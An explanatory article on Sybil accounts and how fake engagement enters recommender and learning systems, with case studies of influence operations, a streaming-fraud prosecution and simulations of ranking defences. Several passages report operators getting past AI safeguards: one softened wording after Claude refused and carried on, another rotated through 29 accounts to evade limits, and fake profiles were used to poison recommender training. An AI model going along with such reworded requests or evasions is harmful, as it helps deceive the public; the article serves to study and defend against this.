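# Sybil accounts and their influence on recommender and learning systems

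## What are Sybil accounts, and how does a platform learn from them?

A Sybil account is one of several accounts on an online service that appear to belong to different people but are controlled by one person or group, the Operator. Social networks, shops, review sites and chatbots use what accounts do as evidence of what people want, so an Operator with a thousand accounts can supply as much evidence as a thousand people. Each view, like, share, comment, rating or follow is an engagement signal that can move a post up a list, change what the service recommends to other users, or become training data for an AI model.

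The name "Sybil" comes from computer security. John Douceur of Microsoft Research used it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for the forging of multiple identities in a peer-to-peer network, where many independent computers share storage or computation without a central server. He credited the term to Brian Zill and cited F. R. Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. An older term, pseudospoofing, had circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list but never became as common.

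### Why one party can pretend to be several

Peer-to-peer networks rely on redundancy for protection. If five computers hold copies of a file, the file survives one hostile machine. The copies give no protection if all five computers belong to the same party, so redundancy works only if distinct parties can be told apart.

Douceur studied that problem in a setting that favours the defenders, where messages always arrive and cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another participant's identity. But participants know each other only through messages. An identity is a label that persists from one message to the next, such as a cryptographic key, and nothing stops a party from making a second key. To find out whether two identities belong to two parties, a participant can ask a trusted agency, run a test, or rely on what other participants report. Douceur examined what the last two methods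 can establish without a trusted agency.

A test has to be a task that two parties could do but one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzle must also be easy enough for the weakest legitimate machine, so a machine with sixteen times its resources can pass as sixteen participants. Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise a single machine can solve one puzzle, free its processor and solve the next under a new name, over and over. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the examiner can keep requesting new excerpts of the data that each identity agreed to hold, but honest participants must then give up most of their disk space to the test.

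Relying on other participants' word creates a different weakness. If the network admits any newcomer for whom *q* existing identities vouch, an attacker who gets *q* identities past the tests can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a single weak machine can gain several identities if honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can show one identity to one group of *q* participants, a new identity to the next group, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants, if ten identities must vouch for each newcomer, the machine ends up with 100 accepted identities. A network that can survive 20% hostile identities would then survive only 0.2% hostile parties.

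Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a system can keep identities distinct only if all parties have nearly equal resources, all of them test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. His argument depends mainly on the practical judgement that no large system meets these conditions, and it is hard to think of one that does.

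Unlike Douceur's networks, a social platform has a company that issues every account and could act as the trusted authority. Mostly, these companies have not checked that each person holds only one account. Alharbi, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Identity Deception Detection*, observed that most platforms asked a new user for a valid email address and verified little else. The authority's job is also hard. Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one identity, as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, and in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person.

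### Bots, paid workers and fan clubs

Whether an account is a Sybil depends on who is behind it, not on whether software runs it. A bot is an account that software runs, and a bot that posts earthquake alerts under a clear label deceives nobody. An Operator can also run forty Sybil accounts by hand. The categories overlap in what Alharbi and colleagues call a social botnet, a group of automated accounts under one controller. They reserve "sockpuppet" for a single fake identity, which someone might create to support their own side of an argument or to return after a ban. Somebody who argues from both a real account and a sockpuppet is carrying out the smallest possible Sybil attack.

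Paid workers are harder to classify. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (Kayes and Iamnitchi, 2015) lists them, along with social robots, separately from Sybil attacks. If a firm pays 500 people to like a post, each from their own account, the likes are insincere but come from 500 different people. If each worker runs twenty accounts, the firm gets 10,000 likes from the same 500 people, and those accounts are Sybils.

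Real people also coordinate openly. Members of a fan club, for example, may agree to stream the same song on Friday without hiding who they are. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while misleading others about who runs them, which includes Sybil networks but not the fan club. This difference matters a great deal to moderators, but it may not appear in the data. If a log records only an account number, an item and an action, 500 likes from fans look the same as 500 likes from Sybil accounts.

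### Where an account's actions enter a platform

The simplest way for a platform to use account activity is to count it, which involves no learning. When an account likes an item, the site adds one to the item's count, and a trending list might sort items by how fast their counts are growing. Kayes and Iamnitchi cite cases in which people used multiple identities to decide electronic votes, inflate the popularity of media and manipulate social search results. If the site later finds the fake accounts, it can subtract their likes to correct the count, though people may already have acted on the false one.

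A recommender, which uses records of past user behaviour to choose the items each user sees, is harder to correct. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the social network X, formerly Twitter, assembled its main feed, using code that the company published in 2025. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, uses trained models to predict how the user will engage with each, filters out posts that are old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. Engineers train these models on logged behaviour, so an account's past actions can affect what other people see.

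Those actions can be very small. In the short-video system that *RECAP* (2026) describes, playing a video for more than seven seconds, or to its end, counts as an "effective view", and scrolling past sooner counts as a negative response. In *Inherit4Rec* (2026), which also deals with short videos, each training example is one user's response to one video, and a day's traffic contains about 50 billion of them. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a similar volume for a platform with more than 400 million daily users, or roughly 125 interactions per user per day.

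The models also take in new data quickly. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, updates a recommender called *OneRec-Think* (2025) every day on new user interactions. For its live-stream advertising, the company trains a model continually and periodically sends the updated version to the live system, according to *TAGR* (2026). An account's activity can therefore affect what other users see the next day. Of 50 billion daily records, a thousand Sybil accounts behaving like average users would supply about one in 400,000. Those records would be a negligible part of the platform's data, but they could be most of the evidence about a new video that few real people have watched.

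Ratings of a chatbot's answers are the remaining entry point. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text, and many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or down. The company can then tune the model to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely. All users share the same model, so a rating from one account can change the answers other people get, even to questions that account never asked.

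### One training step

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model so that its predictions fit the data better. Real models have millions or billions of these numbers, but a model with only one shows how the adjustment works.

Let the model's single number, *w*, be its prediction of the rating that a film will get on a scale from 1 to 5. At the moment *w* is 3. An account gives the film a 5. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits, and a common choice is the square of the error:

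loss = (*w* − 5)² = (3 − 5)² = 4

The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as *w* changes. For this loss the slope is 2(*w* − 5), which is −4 when *w* is 3. The minus sign means that the loss falls as *w* rises, so training should raise *w*. The amplitude is the size of the gradient without its sign, here 4. Training does not apply the whole gradient at once. It multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result. With a learning rate of 0.1:

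new *w* = 3 − 0.1 × (−4) = 3.4

The loss has dropped from 4 to 2.56. If another account now gives a 5, the gradient is only −3.2 and *w* moves to 3.72. A rating of 3 at the start would have had a gradient of zero and changed nothing, since the model already predicted 3. How much an account changes the model therefore depends partly on how far its data are from the current prediction. In a larger model, it also depends on several other things.

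Engineers usually choose much smaller steps. *UniFormer* used a learning rate of 0.001 on its industrial data, and at that rate the first rating would have moved the toy model from 3 to 3.004. When a model has many numbers, the gradient has one slope for each, and its amplitude is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, so slopes of 3 and −4 give an amplitude of 5.

### How a recommender represents taste

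Most modern recommenders give each user and each item a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict interest from how well the two lists match. A common measure of the match is the dot product, which multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results. Suppose the first position stands for cooking and the second for football. A user with the list (0.9, 0.1) and a cooking video with (0.8, 0.2) score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same user and a football video with (0.1, 0.9) score 0.18, so the system ranks the cooking video higher. In a real system, training finds numbers that predict behaviour. Nobody assigns meanings to the positions, and most positions have no simple label.

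X (2026) uses this method to find posts from accounts that a user does not follow. One part of the model turns the user's engagement history into an embedding, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. A known weakness of this method, described in TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), is that a single embedding cannot represent someone with several unrelated interests. TikTok's alternative generates several embeddings for each user and retrieves items near each one.

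Embeddings allow an account's like to affect recommendations to people who have no connection with that account. Suppose the cooking fan likes a new video with the list (0.5, 0.5). The model had predicted 0.5 and the like counts as 1, so a training step with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the video's list to (0.59, 0.51), closer to the fan's own. For a stranger with the list (0.8, 0.3), the video's score rises from 0.55 to about 0.63, although the stranger has done nothing. For a football fan with (0.1, 0.9), it rises only from 0.50 to about 0.52. The like therefore raises the video's score mainly for people whose past behaviour resembles that of the account that gave it.

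Retrieval only produces candidates. To put them in order, X predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of a range of actions and adds up the predictions:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The company changes these weights, and in August 2026 it published a set that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the model's predictions about one viewer, and that the formula contains no count of likes or reports already given. Some readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing the weight of a report by that of a like, that one report cancels 468 likes. Fake likes can still matter, but only by changing the predictions,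 through either what the model learns or the data it predicts from.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much Sybil accounts matter on X. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where X's 2025 code depends on models, services, lists or settings that the company did not release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

Suppose ninety people each rate a film 3, and one Operator rates it 5 from ten accounts. A one-number model trained on these hundred ratings with squared error settles at their average, 3.2. If the Operator had only one account, the average would be 3.02. A system that counts each account as a person gives more influence to anyone with more accounts, and in this example it counts ninety-one people as a hundred. How much influence do extra accounts add in systems far more complicated than an average, and what can a platform do about it?

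## What do real networks look like, and how many people run them?

Investigators have documented networks of a few hundred to about 200,000 accounts, but they can rarely say how many people run them. What they know depends on which records they can see. A social platform can see accounts, devices and logins. An AI company can see what a customer asked its model to write or build, but usually not what happened to the material afterwards. Prosecutors can obtain emails and contracts, so the most detailed evidence of who did what comes from the criminal case against a North Carolina musician who used thousands of accounts to stream his own songs.

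### Seventy newsrooms and one agency

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine political influence operations whose organisers used its AI model, Claude. One of them published through about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms and carried the bylines of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments to draw attention to the articles. Anthropic traced the network to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

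Claude wrote the articles, some from scratch and others by rewriting genuine reporting for a particular country and political side. The instructions fixed the length and layout so that software could publish the results. The network put out at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 per site. The network might give one story opposite slants for two audiences, add politics to a story that had none, or reuse a story in an unrelated country without its original context. A campaign for a single cause would have little use for opposite slants, and Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence and took whichever side the client paid for.

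The clients remain unknown. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic suspected at least one customer with a stake in Congo's conflict with Rwanda, partly because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo. The articles are weaker evidence because only 318 of them, under 4% of the total, were about Congo, though those usually took the Congolese government's side. Anthropic found no sign that any government directed the work.

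Shared infrastructure and timing connected the sites. Their domains dated from the same ten weeks in mid-2025, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Outsiders who have the list of sites can check some of this, but not the link to the Claude account, so the agency's identification rests largely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic also didn't say how many people used the account, which could have been one employee or a whole office.

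### Election influence as a product

Another Operator in Anthropic's report sold access to its network. It had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a news site called "Malaysia Pulse", and dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Anthropic linked the Operator to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The Operator presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations.

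Here the Operator used Claude to write code as well as text. The code included dashboards for managing the accounts and tracking the likes and views they produced for each person they promoted. Other software combined census and election data with millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty. Claude also rewrote articles for Malaysia Pulse. Some came from legitimate Malaysian media and some from Russian and Chinese state outlets, whose names the site removed so that the articles would pass as independent local journalism. Claude refused several requests and at one point identified a dossier as material for political defamation, but the Operator then softened the wording and carried on.

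A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting Prime Minister, but did not report who made it or whether the Prime Minister knew. If 1,000 accounts supplied those views, they would need to average 1,000 each. A view count is therefore weak evidence of how many accounts produced it, and even weaker evidence of how many people did.

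The dashboard also showed figures in the millions for a senior government official. Anthropic could not verify them, and a firm that sells views has a reason to exaggerate. The Operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. As with the French agency, the size of the staff is unknown. When a company sells access to a platform like this, the people who decide what to promote may not work in the same place as the people who maintain the accounts.

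### Ten thousand listeners

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes a scheme that ran from about 2017 to 2024, in which Smith used automated accounts to play songs he owned on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. The accounts had no political message and needed no human audience. Music streaming services set aside part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to the number of streams, so each fake stream takes a small payment away from other musicians.

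In his emails, Smith counted 1,040 accounts in October 2017, each able to play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the accounts generated 80.9 million streams in a single month of 2023, about four times the 2017 rate. If each account still played 636 songs a day, Smith would have needed a little over 4,000 accounts to reach that total.

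Smith also needed a large supply of songs, because too many streams on one song would arouse suspicion and his own catalogue was too small. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, who supplied thousands of songs a week and eventually hundreds of thousands. Smith released them under randomly generated artist names, such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Screams. In 2019 the chief executive reminded him that they were making "instant music". The scheme used AI only to produce content. Smith paid people abroad and co-conspirators in the United States to sign up the accounts.

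The indictment refers to at least four co-conspirators by number, besides the paid workers. In 2019 the promoter and the chief executive were each receiving 10% of the proceeds. Even with private emails as evidence, it is easier to identify the roles than to count the people, though it is clear who was in charge.

A distributor warned Smith about suspicious streams in March 2018, six years before the indictment. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department called the case its first criminal prosecution over AI-assisted streaming fraud. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reported that prosecutors had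 pushed for a sentence closer to four years. The sum at issue fell from more than $10 million in the indictment to more than $8 million in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026).

### Which accounts publish and which amplify

In the French network, the news sites and their matching X accounts published, and the 250 commenters promoted what they published. Smith's listening accounts published nothing. Publishing adds an item to a platform's data, which the recommender may or may not show to anyone, while amplifying adds engagement signals about an item, whether or not the network made it. A network can use nearly all its accounts for amplification and rely on very few sources, as the Malaysian platform did with its single news site.

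Some accounts only supply views for content that other accounts in the network post. In September 2026, videos appeared on X in which well-known actors and musicians seemed to attack the Democratic Party before the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 such clips, all bearing the CNN logo, based on information from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. At least eight of the posts went up on 11 and 12 September. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates.

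The Insider attributed the videos to Matryoshka, a bot network with links to Russia. BFM.ru's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the October report, cites social media analysts who also tied the posts to Matryoshka, and describes the operation as state-backed. The number of people who run the bots remains unclear.

Other accounts specialise in comments. Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues (2026), in *Фабрика суспільної думки* ("The Factory of Public Opinion"), analysed 94 million comments on 116 Ukrainian YouTube channels. They attributed more than 8 million comments to 42,000 bots, an average of about 190 each. The bots were often the first to comment on news videos, where they provoked quarrels, attacked the Ukrainian government and army, and repeated Russian propaganda. We can't tell from such a total whether one organisation ran all the accounts or several ran them separately.

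Amplifiers can also be real people. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. Its organisers invent a story, for example that the wife of Ukraine's president spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery, and place it online. They then use social media influencers, much as marketing companies do, to bring it to communities that would like it to be true. If it catches on, people repeat it without knowing where it came from. By that stage the campaign needs no Sybil accounts, and a count of fake accounts would miss most of the people spreading the story.

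### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. According to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026), X suspected a Chinese origin, and 200 of the accounts (about 0.1%) had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy. For instance, they complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Most of the attention went to these 200 accounts.

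TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X gave no further detail about who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the other 199,000 or so were doing. Those others might have pushed other topics, sold spam or sat unused. X called the accounts a single farm but published nothing that would let an outsider check whether one operator ran them all.

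Linvill looked for the posts about data centres by searching an archive of data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. The search would have missed accounts that never used the hashtag, which may be as many as 140 of the 200. The accounts he found look like a small campaign that X shut down within days, about seven months before the announcement.

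The hashtag was "capacityauction", a reference to the auctions in which a US grid operator secures future electricity supply. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published two months before X's statement, includes the same hashtag. It describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked for short comments and comic strips about those auctions. Fake accounts then posted the results on X. The two companies quite possibly reported the same campaign, X from the accounts and OpenAI from the prompts. If so, it should be counted as one network.

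OpenAI could say more than X about the people behind the campaign, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". They were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them. Much of what they asked for was ordinary office work, such as polishing reports, extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets.

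A second group of users, whose campaign OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", made comments and cartoons criticising US trade and technology policy. One of them described the accounts they controlled as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with posts. The prompts used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. OpenAI also linked the users to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Those accounts repeatedly promoted the campaign's posts, but none seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

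OpenAI's conclusions about the Operators depend on private prompts and uploaded documents that outsiders cannot inspect. The company also had a stake, since one campaign attacked the data centres it relies on and the other attacked OpenAI itself. Its findings may well be right, but an independent check is more important here than usual.

Such checks used to be more common. DiResta (2026) recalled in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that platforms often released data on the accounts they had removed, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Login patterns and device information could convince Twitter that a network operated from China, but they did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Later in 2026, a claim circulated that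 Ukrainian strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. DiResta (2026) found in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that the evidence did not show this, and that researchers' shrinking access to data made the claim harder to check.

### The main cases compared

| Case | Accounts | Known operators | Content | Goal | How found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency | About 70 on X paired with news sites, plus over 250 commenters | LKM Company, through one Claude account; headcount and clients unknown | Original and rewritten news in about 20 languages | Political influence for paying clients | Anthropic was investigating influence operations in the region |
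| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 on X | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri; headcount unknown | Rewritten news, false dossiers, artificial views | Election influence for sale | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Michael Smith | Up to 10,000 on streaming services | Smith, at least four co-conspirators, paid sign-up workers | Hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs | Royalties | Distributors and a streaming service flagged his streams from 2018 |
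| X's bot farm | About 200,000, of which 200 posted on AI and energy | Unknown; X suspects a Chinese origin | Links and cartoons about electricity costs, from the 200 | Unknown for the other accounts | X's safety team; Linvill checked a small part |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Total unknown | Probably a team at a private Chinese company; headcount unknown | Comments and comic strips | Opposition to US data centres; harassment of dissidents | OpenAI, from ChatGPT use |
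| Tech and Tariffs | Total unknown | Unknown | Comments and cartoons | Criticism of US policy and of OpenAI | OpenAI, from ChatGPT use and links between X accounts |
| Matryoshka videos | Total unknown | Unknown; analysts point to Russian state backing | Fabricated celebrity videos with inflated view counts | Influence on the US midterms | Antibot4Navalny and other analysts |

Smith is the only named person here who has admitted guilt in court. Anthropic supplied the company name for the French and Malaysian networks, and even the total of 200,000 for X's bot farm comes only from X.

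### What AI has changed in staffing

The clearest change is that one person can now produce much more. Anthropic described a single user in Kenya who requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to sound like ordinary citizens. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same user ran an identical process for retail brands. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that used Claude to generate batches of 15 invented headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in support of a party that had lost power. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around the service's limits, and so was also an Operator of Sybil accounts on the AI service.

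The largest network that Anthropic ascribed to one user had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and the company linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The same user wrote testimony for delivery at the United Nations, prepared files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. This work might once have taken an office of researchers, writers and translators. But it was not an ordinary one-person operation, because the user was also paying for the social media network and the results were intended for senior officials.

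AI has also reduced the need for people in a network to talk to each other. Anthropic connected one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operation ran on a shared AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent's memory held lists of approved sources and banned words, and one member loaded the group's founding doctrine for others to reuse. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session, but at least four people still worked on the campaign, and a committee approved what it published.

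These cases don't measure how many jobs AI has replaced. Anthropic often writes that a task would otherwise have needed a full team, which is a reasonable guess, but it did not compare the same operation before and after adopting AI. AI companies also learn only about networks that use their models. Their reports will miss an operator who pays people to write comments by hand or runs a freely downloadable model on private computers. The companies' cases can show that one person can now run a sizeable campaign, but not that most campaigns are now run by fewer people.

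Some organisations have kept their staff and used AI to manage them. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, ran a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station. The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then scored the staff's articles against political criteria and asked Claude whom to dismiss.

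## How does fake engagement reach real people's feeds?

A network of Sybil accounts can give a video a million views without any real person seeing it. The video reaches real people's feeds only if the fake engagement raises its ranking score enough to displace something they would otherwise have seen.

Suppose an Operator's accounts all watch a new cooking video to the end and like it. The platform logs these engagement signals along with everyone else's, and they raise the video's score, either through a simple count or through what the model learns from them. When the recommender next ranks videos for a real user who watches cooking, this one might rank 8th instead of 40th. If the app loads ten videos at a time, the video is now in the user's first batch. The platform also logs whether the user watches it or scrolls past, and the next ranking uses that real reaction along with the fake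 ones.

### Three rounds of a toy recommender

A recommender might show a video to ten real users for each like it received in the previous round, ignoring older likes. If an operator uses fake accounts to give the video 100 likes at the start and then stops, 1,000 real users see it in the first round. The table compares a video that 2% of viewers like with one that 15% like.

| Round | Viewers, if 2% like it | New likes | Viewers, if 15% like it | New likes |
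|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 1,500 | 225 |
| 3 | 40 | about 1 | 2,250 | about 338 |

What matters is how many new likes each like produces:

new likes per like = users shown the video per like × share of them who like it

For the first video this is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so each round is a fifth of the size of the one before. Even if the rounds went on forever, the total audience would be only 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1,250. For the second video it is 1.5, so each round is 50% larger than the one before, until the recommender runs out of people who might like the video. At the break-even response rate of 10%, every round is the same size.

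If the Operator adds another 100 fake likes every round, the unpopular video stays in circulation, with an audience that levels off at 1,250 per round, but it starts to disappear as soon as the fake likes stop. The popular video soon spreads without the Operator's help. Starting from one genuine like, it would take between eleven and twelve rounds to reach 100 likes, so the fake likes mainly gave it a head start. That head start can still matter a great deal, because a new video with one like may never get a second viewer.

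A real recommender ranks the video separately for each user and against many competitors, so there is no single break-even rate. The same video may stop spreading among football fans while it continues to spread among cooks.

### Two pushes on real platforms

A botnet that posted about the Syrian civil war in 2012 got little response from real users. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, followed its 130 Twitter accounts for 35 weeks, until Twitter suspended it. For each week they listed the 100 most retweeted tweets in their collection, and 181 of the botnet's tweets appeared on these lists. One ranked fourth with 1,041 retweets, all from the botnet. Accounts that probably belonged to real people retweeted only 15 of the 181.

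One of those 15, a link to a political cartoon, had 237 retweets from people and 1,043 from the botnet. The tweets that people retweeted most were opinions, but the botnet mostly posted news. Opinions made up 12% of its original tweets, compared with 45% of those by ordinary Arabic-speaking users. Retweets don't measure how many people saw a tweet and ignored it, but on this evidence very few of the botnet's tweets spread without its help.

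A push from a platform itself had much longer-lasting effects. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the recommender added a small bonus, *b*, to the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*

The bonus stopped once a user had received one such video, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users eligible for the bonus with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the eligible group during the campaign week, the opposite of the campaign's aim. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher.

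For eight weeks after the campaign, the eligible users' feeds also contained about 4% more gaming videos than other users' feeds, more anime and sport, and fewer videos about books and cars. Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity entertainment, and that it corrected this once they responded to the videos. The videos may also have changed people's behaviour directly by advertising celebrities.

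Sybil accounts have to raise *f*, the part of the formula that the recommender calculates from data, because they cannot add a bonus themselves. The experiment did not test how easily they could raise *f*, but it suggests that one extra showing can have effects for weeks if real users respond.

### CoSimRec: the whole loop in a simulation

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) used a small simulated platform to study fake engagement through the whole loop without experimenting on real users. The platform had 200 accounts and 1,000 items, and a coordinated group promoted 40 of the items. The accounts' histories and the other items were based on three public datasets: news clicks (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (LastFM).

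Each run lasted 30 steps. At every step, the coordinated accounts engaged with their target items. The recommender then updated its data and gave each ordinary user a list of ten items. A formula determined how likely the user was to click, like, comment on or share each item, based partly on the user's interests and the item's quality and popularity. Those reactions went into the data for the next step.

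Li and colleagues used two measures, both of which exclude the coordinated accounts. The first is the target items' share of places in ordinary users' lists. The second is the targets' share of ordinary users' engagement, where a click or like counts as 1, a comment as 2 and a share as 3. If a user has one target in a list of ten, clicks on it and shares a different item, the targets have 10% of the places and 25% of the engagement. The researchers trusted the first measure more because the second depends directly on their formula for how people react.

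Some target items would appear in lists even without a campaign, so the researchers repeated each run with the same users and items but no coordinated activity, and subtracted the result. The table gives the increase in the targets' share of places, in percentage points, averaged over ten pairs of runs.

| Recommender | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
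| Feedback | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

The random recommender ignored all engagement, so the campaign had no effect on it. The popularity recommender ranked items by their accumulated engagement. The feedback recommender combined popularity with freshness, quality, the user's interests and the behaviour of similar users. On news, it was more vulnerable than the popularity recommender, even with these personal signals. Li and colleagues suggested that music was so vulnerable because people listen to the same artists repeatedly, which lets popularity build up, but they did not test this.

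Recommenders that learn embeddings also varied in how much they boosted the targets. For music, matrix factorisation, a standard way to learn embeddings from a table of users and items, gave the targets an extra 25.9 points. A version trained to rank the items a user had chosen above the rest gave them only 1.5. Both gave the targets little for news and films.

In another test, the researchers added fake profiles to the training data of LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. At a fake-profile ratio of 5%, a little-known film rose by about 1,250 places without anybody seeing it, because it never entered a top-20 list. At 20%, it entered one 97% of the time. In a separate test of the full loop with nine films, a ratio of 15% had essentially no effect on what ordinary users saw, and 25% gave the target film about 3.5 points.

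The large figure for music comes from a very small platform. When the researchers increased the number of users to 1,000 but kept the campaign the same size, its effect on music recommendations shrank. They also compared accounts that concentrated on shared targets within short periods with accounts that spread out their activity. The concentrated accounts had more effect, but they also produced about twice as many interactions (1,120 against 552), so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of volume.

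### Which changes to the ranking helped

Li and colleagues then tested changes to the ranking meant to resist the campaign. Penalising items with synchronised engagement reduced the targets' share of places in all six combinations of dataset and recommender. Giving less weight to popularity had erratic results, partly because it also demoted items that real users had made popular. Making the lists more varied, or penalising items with near-duplicate content, often had no effect on the targets' share or even raised it, because these changes could push down the targets' competitors and leave the targets where they were.

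A penalty for low credibility removed more than 98% of the targets' exposure in several cases, but it used the simulation's own list of suspect items, which no real platform has. The synchronisation penalty is more realistic because platforms can see when accounts act, though the simulation assumed that they could measure coordination without error. On a real service, a fan club whose members all stream the same song on Friday might also trigger the penalty.

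### Coordinated accounts in real retweet data

Researchers can also examine what part coordinated accounts played in spreading posts that have already circulated. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways with Twitter data.

The first method treats the spread of a post as a tree, called a cascade, in which each branch leads from one account to another that retweeted the post from it. The score is the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated account, divided by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the tree. If three coordinated accounts led to six ordinary retweets, and the three best positions would have led to 60, the score is 10%, which does not mean that the accounts caused 10% of the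 retweets.

In 4,116 cascades from the 2019 UK general election, the score was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts, and was often about 10% in larger cascades with more of them. The branches are partly guesswork. Twitter's data did not record whose retweet a person had seen, so the researchers assumed that people retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed.

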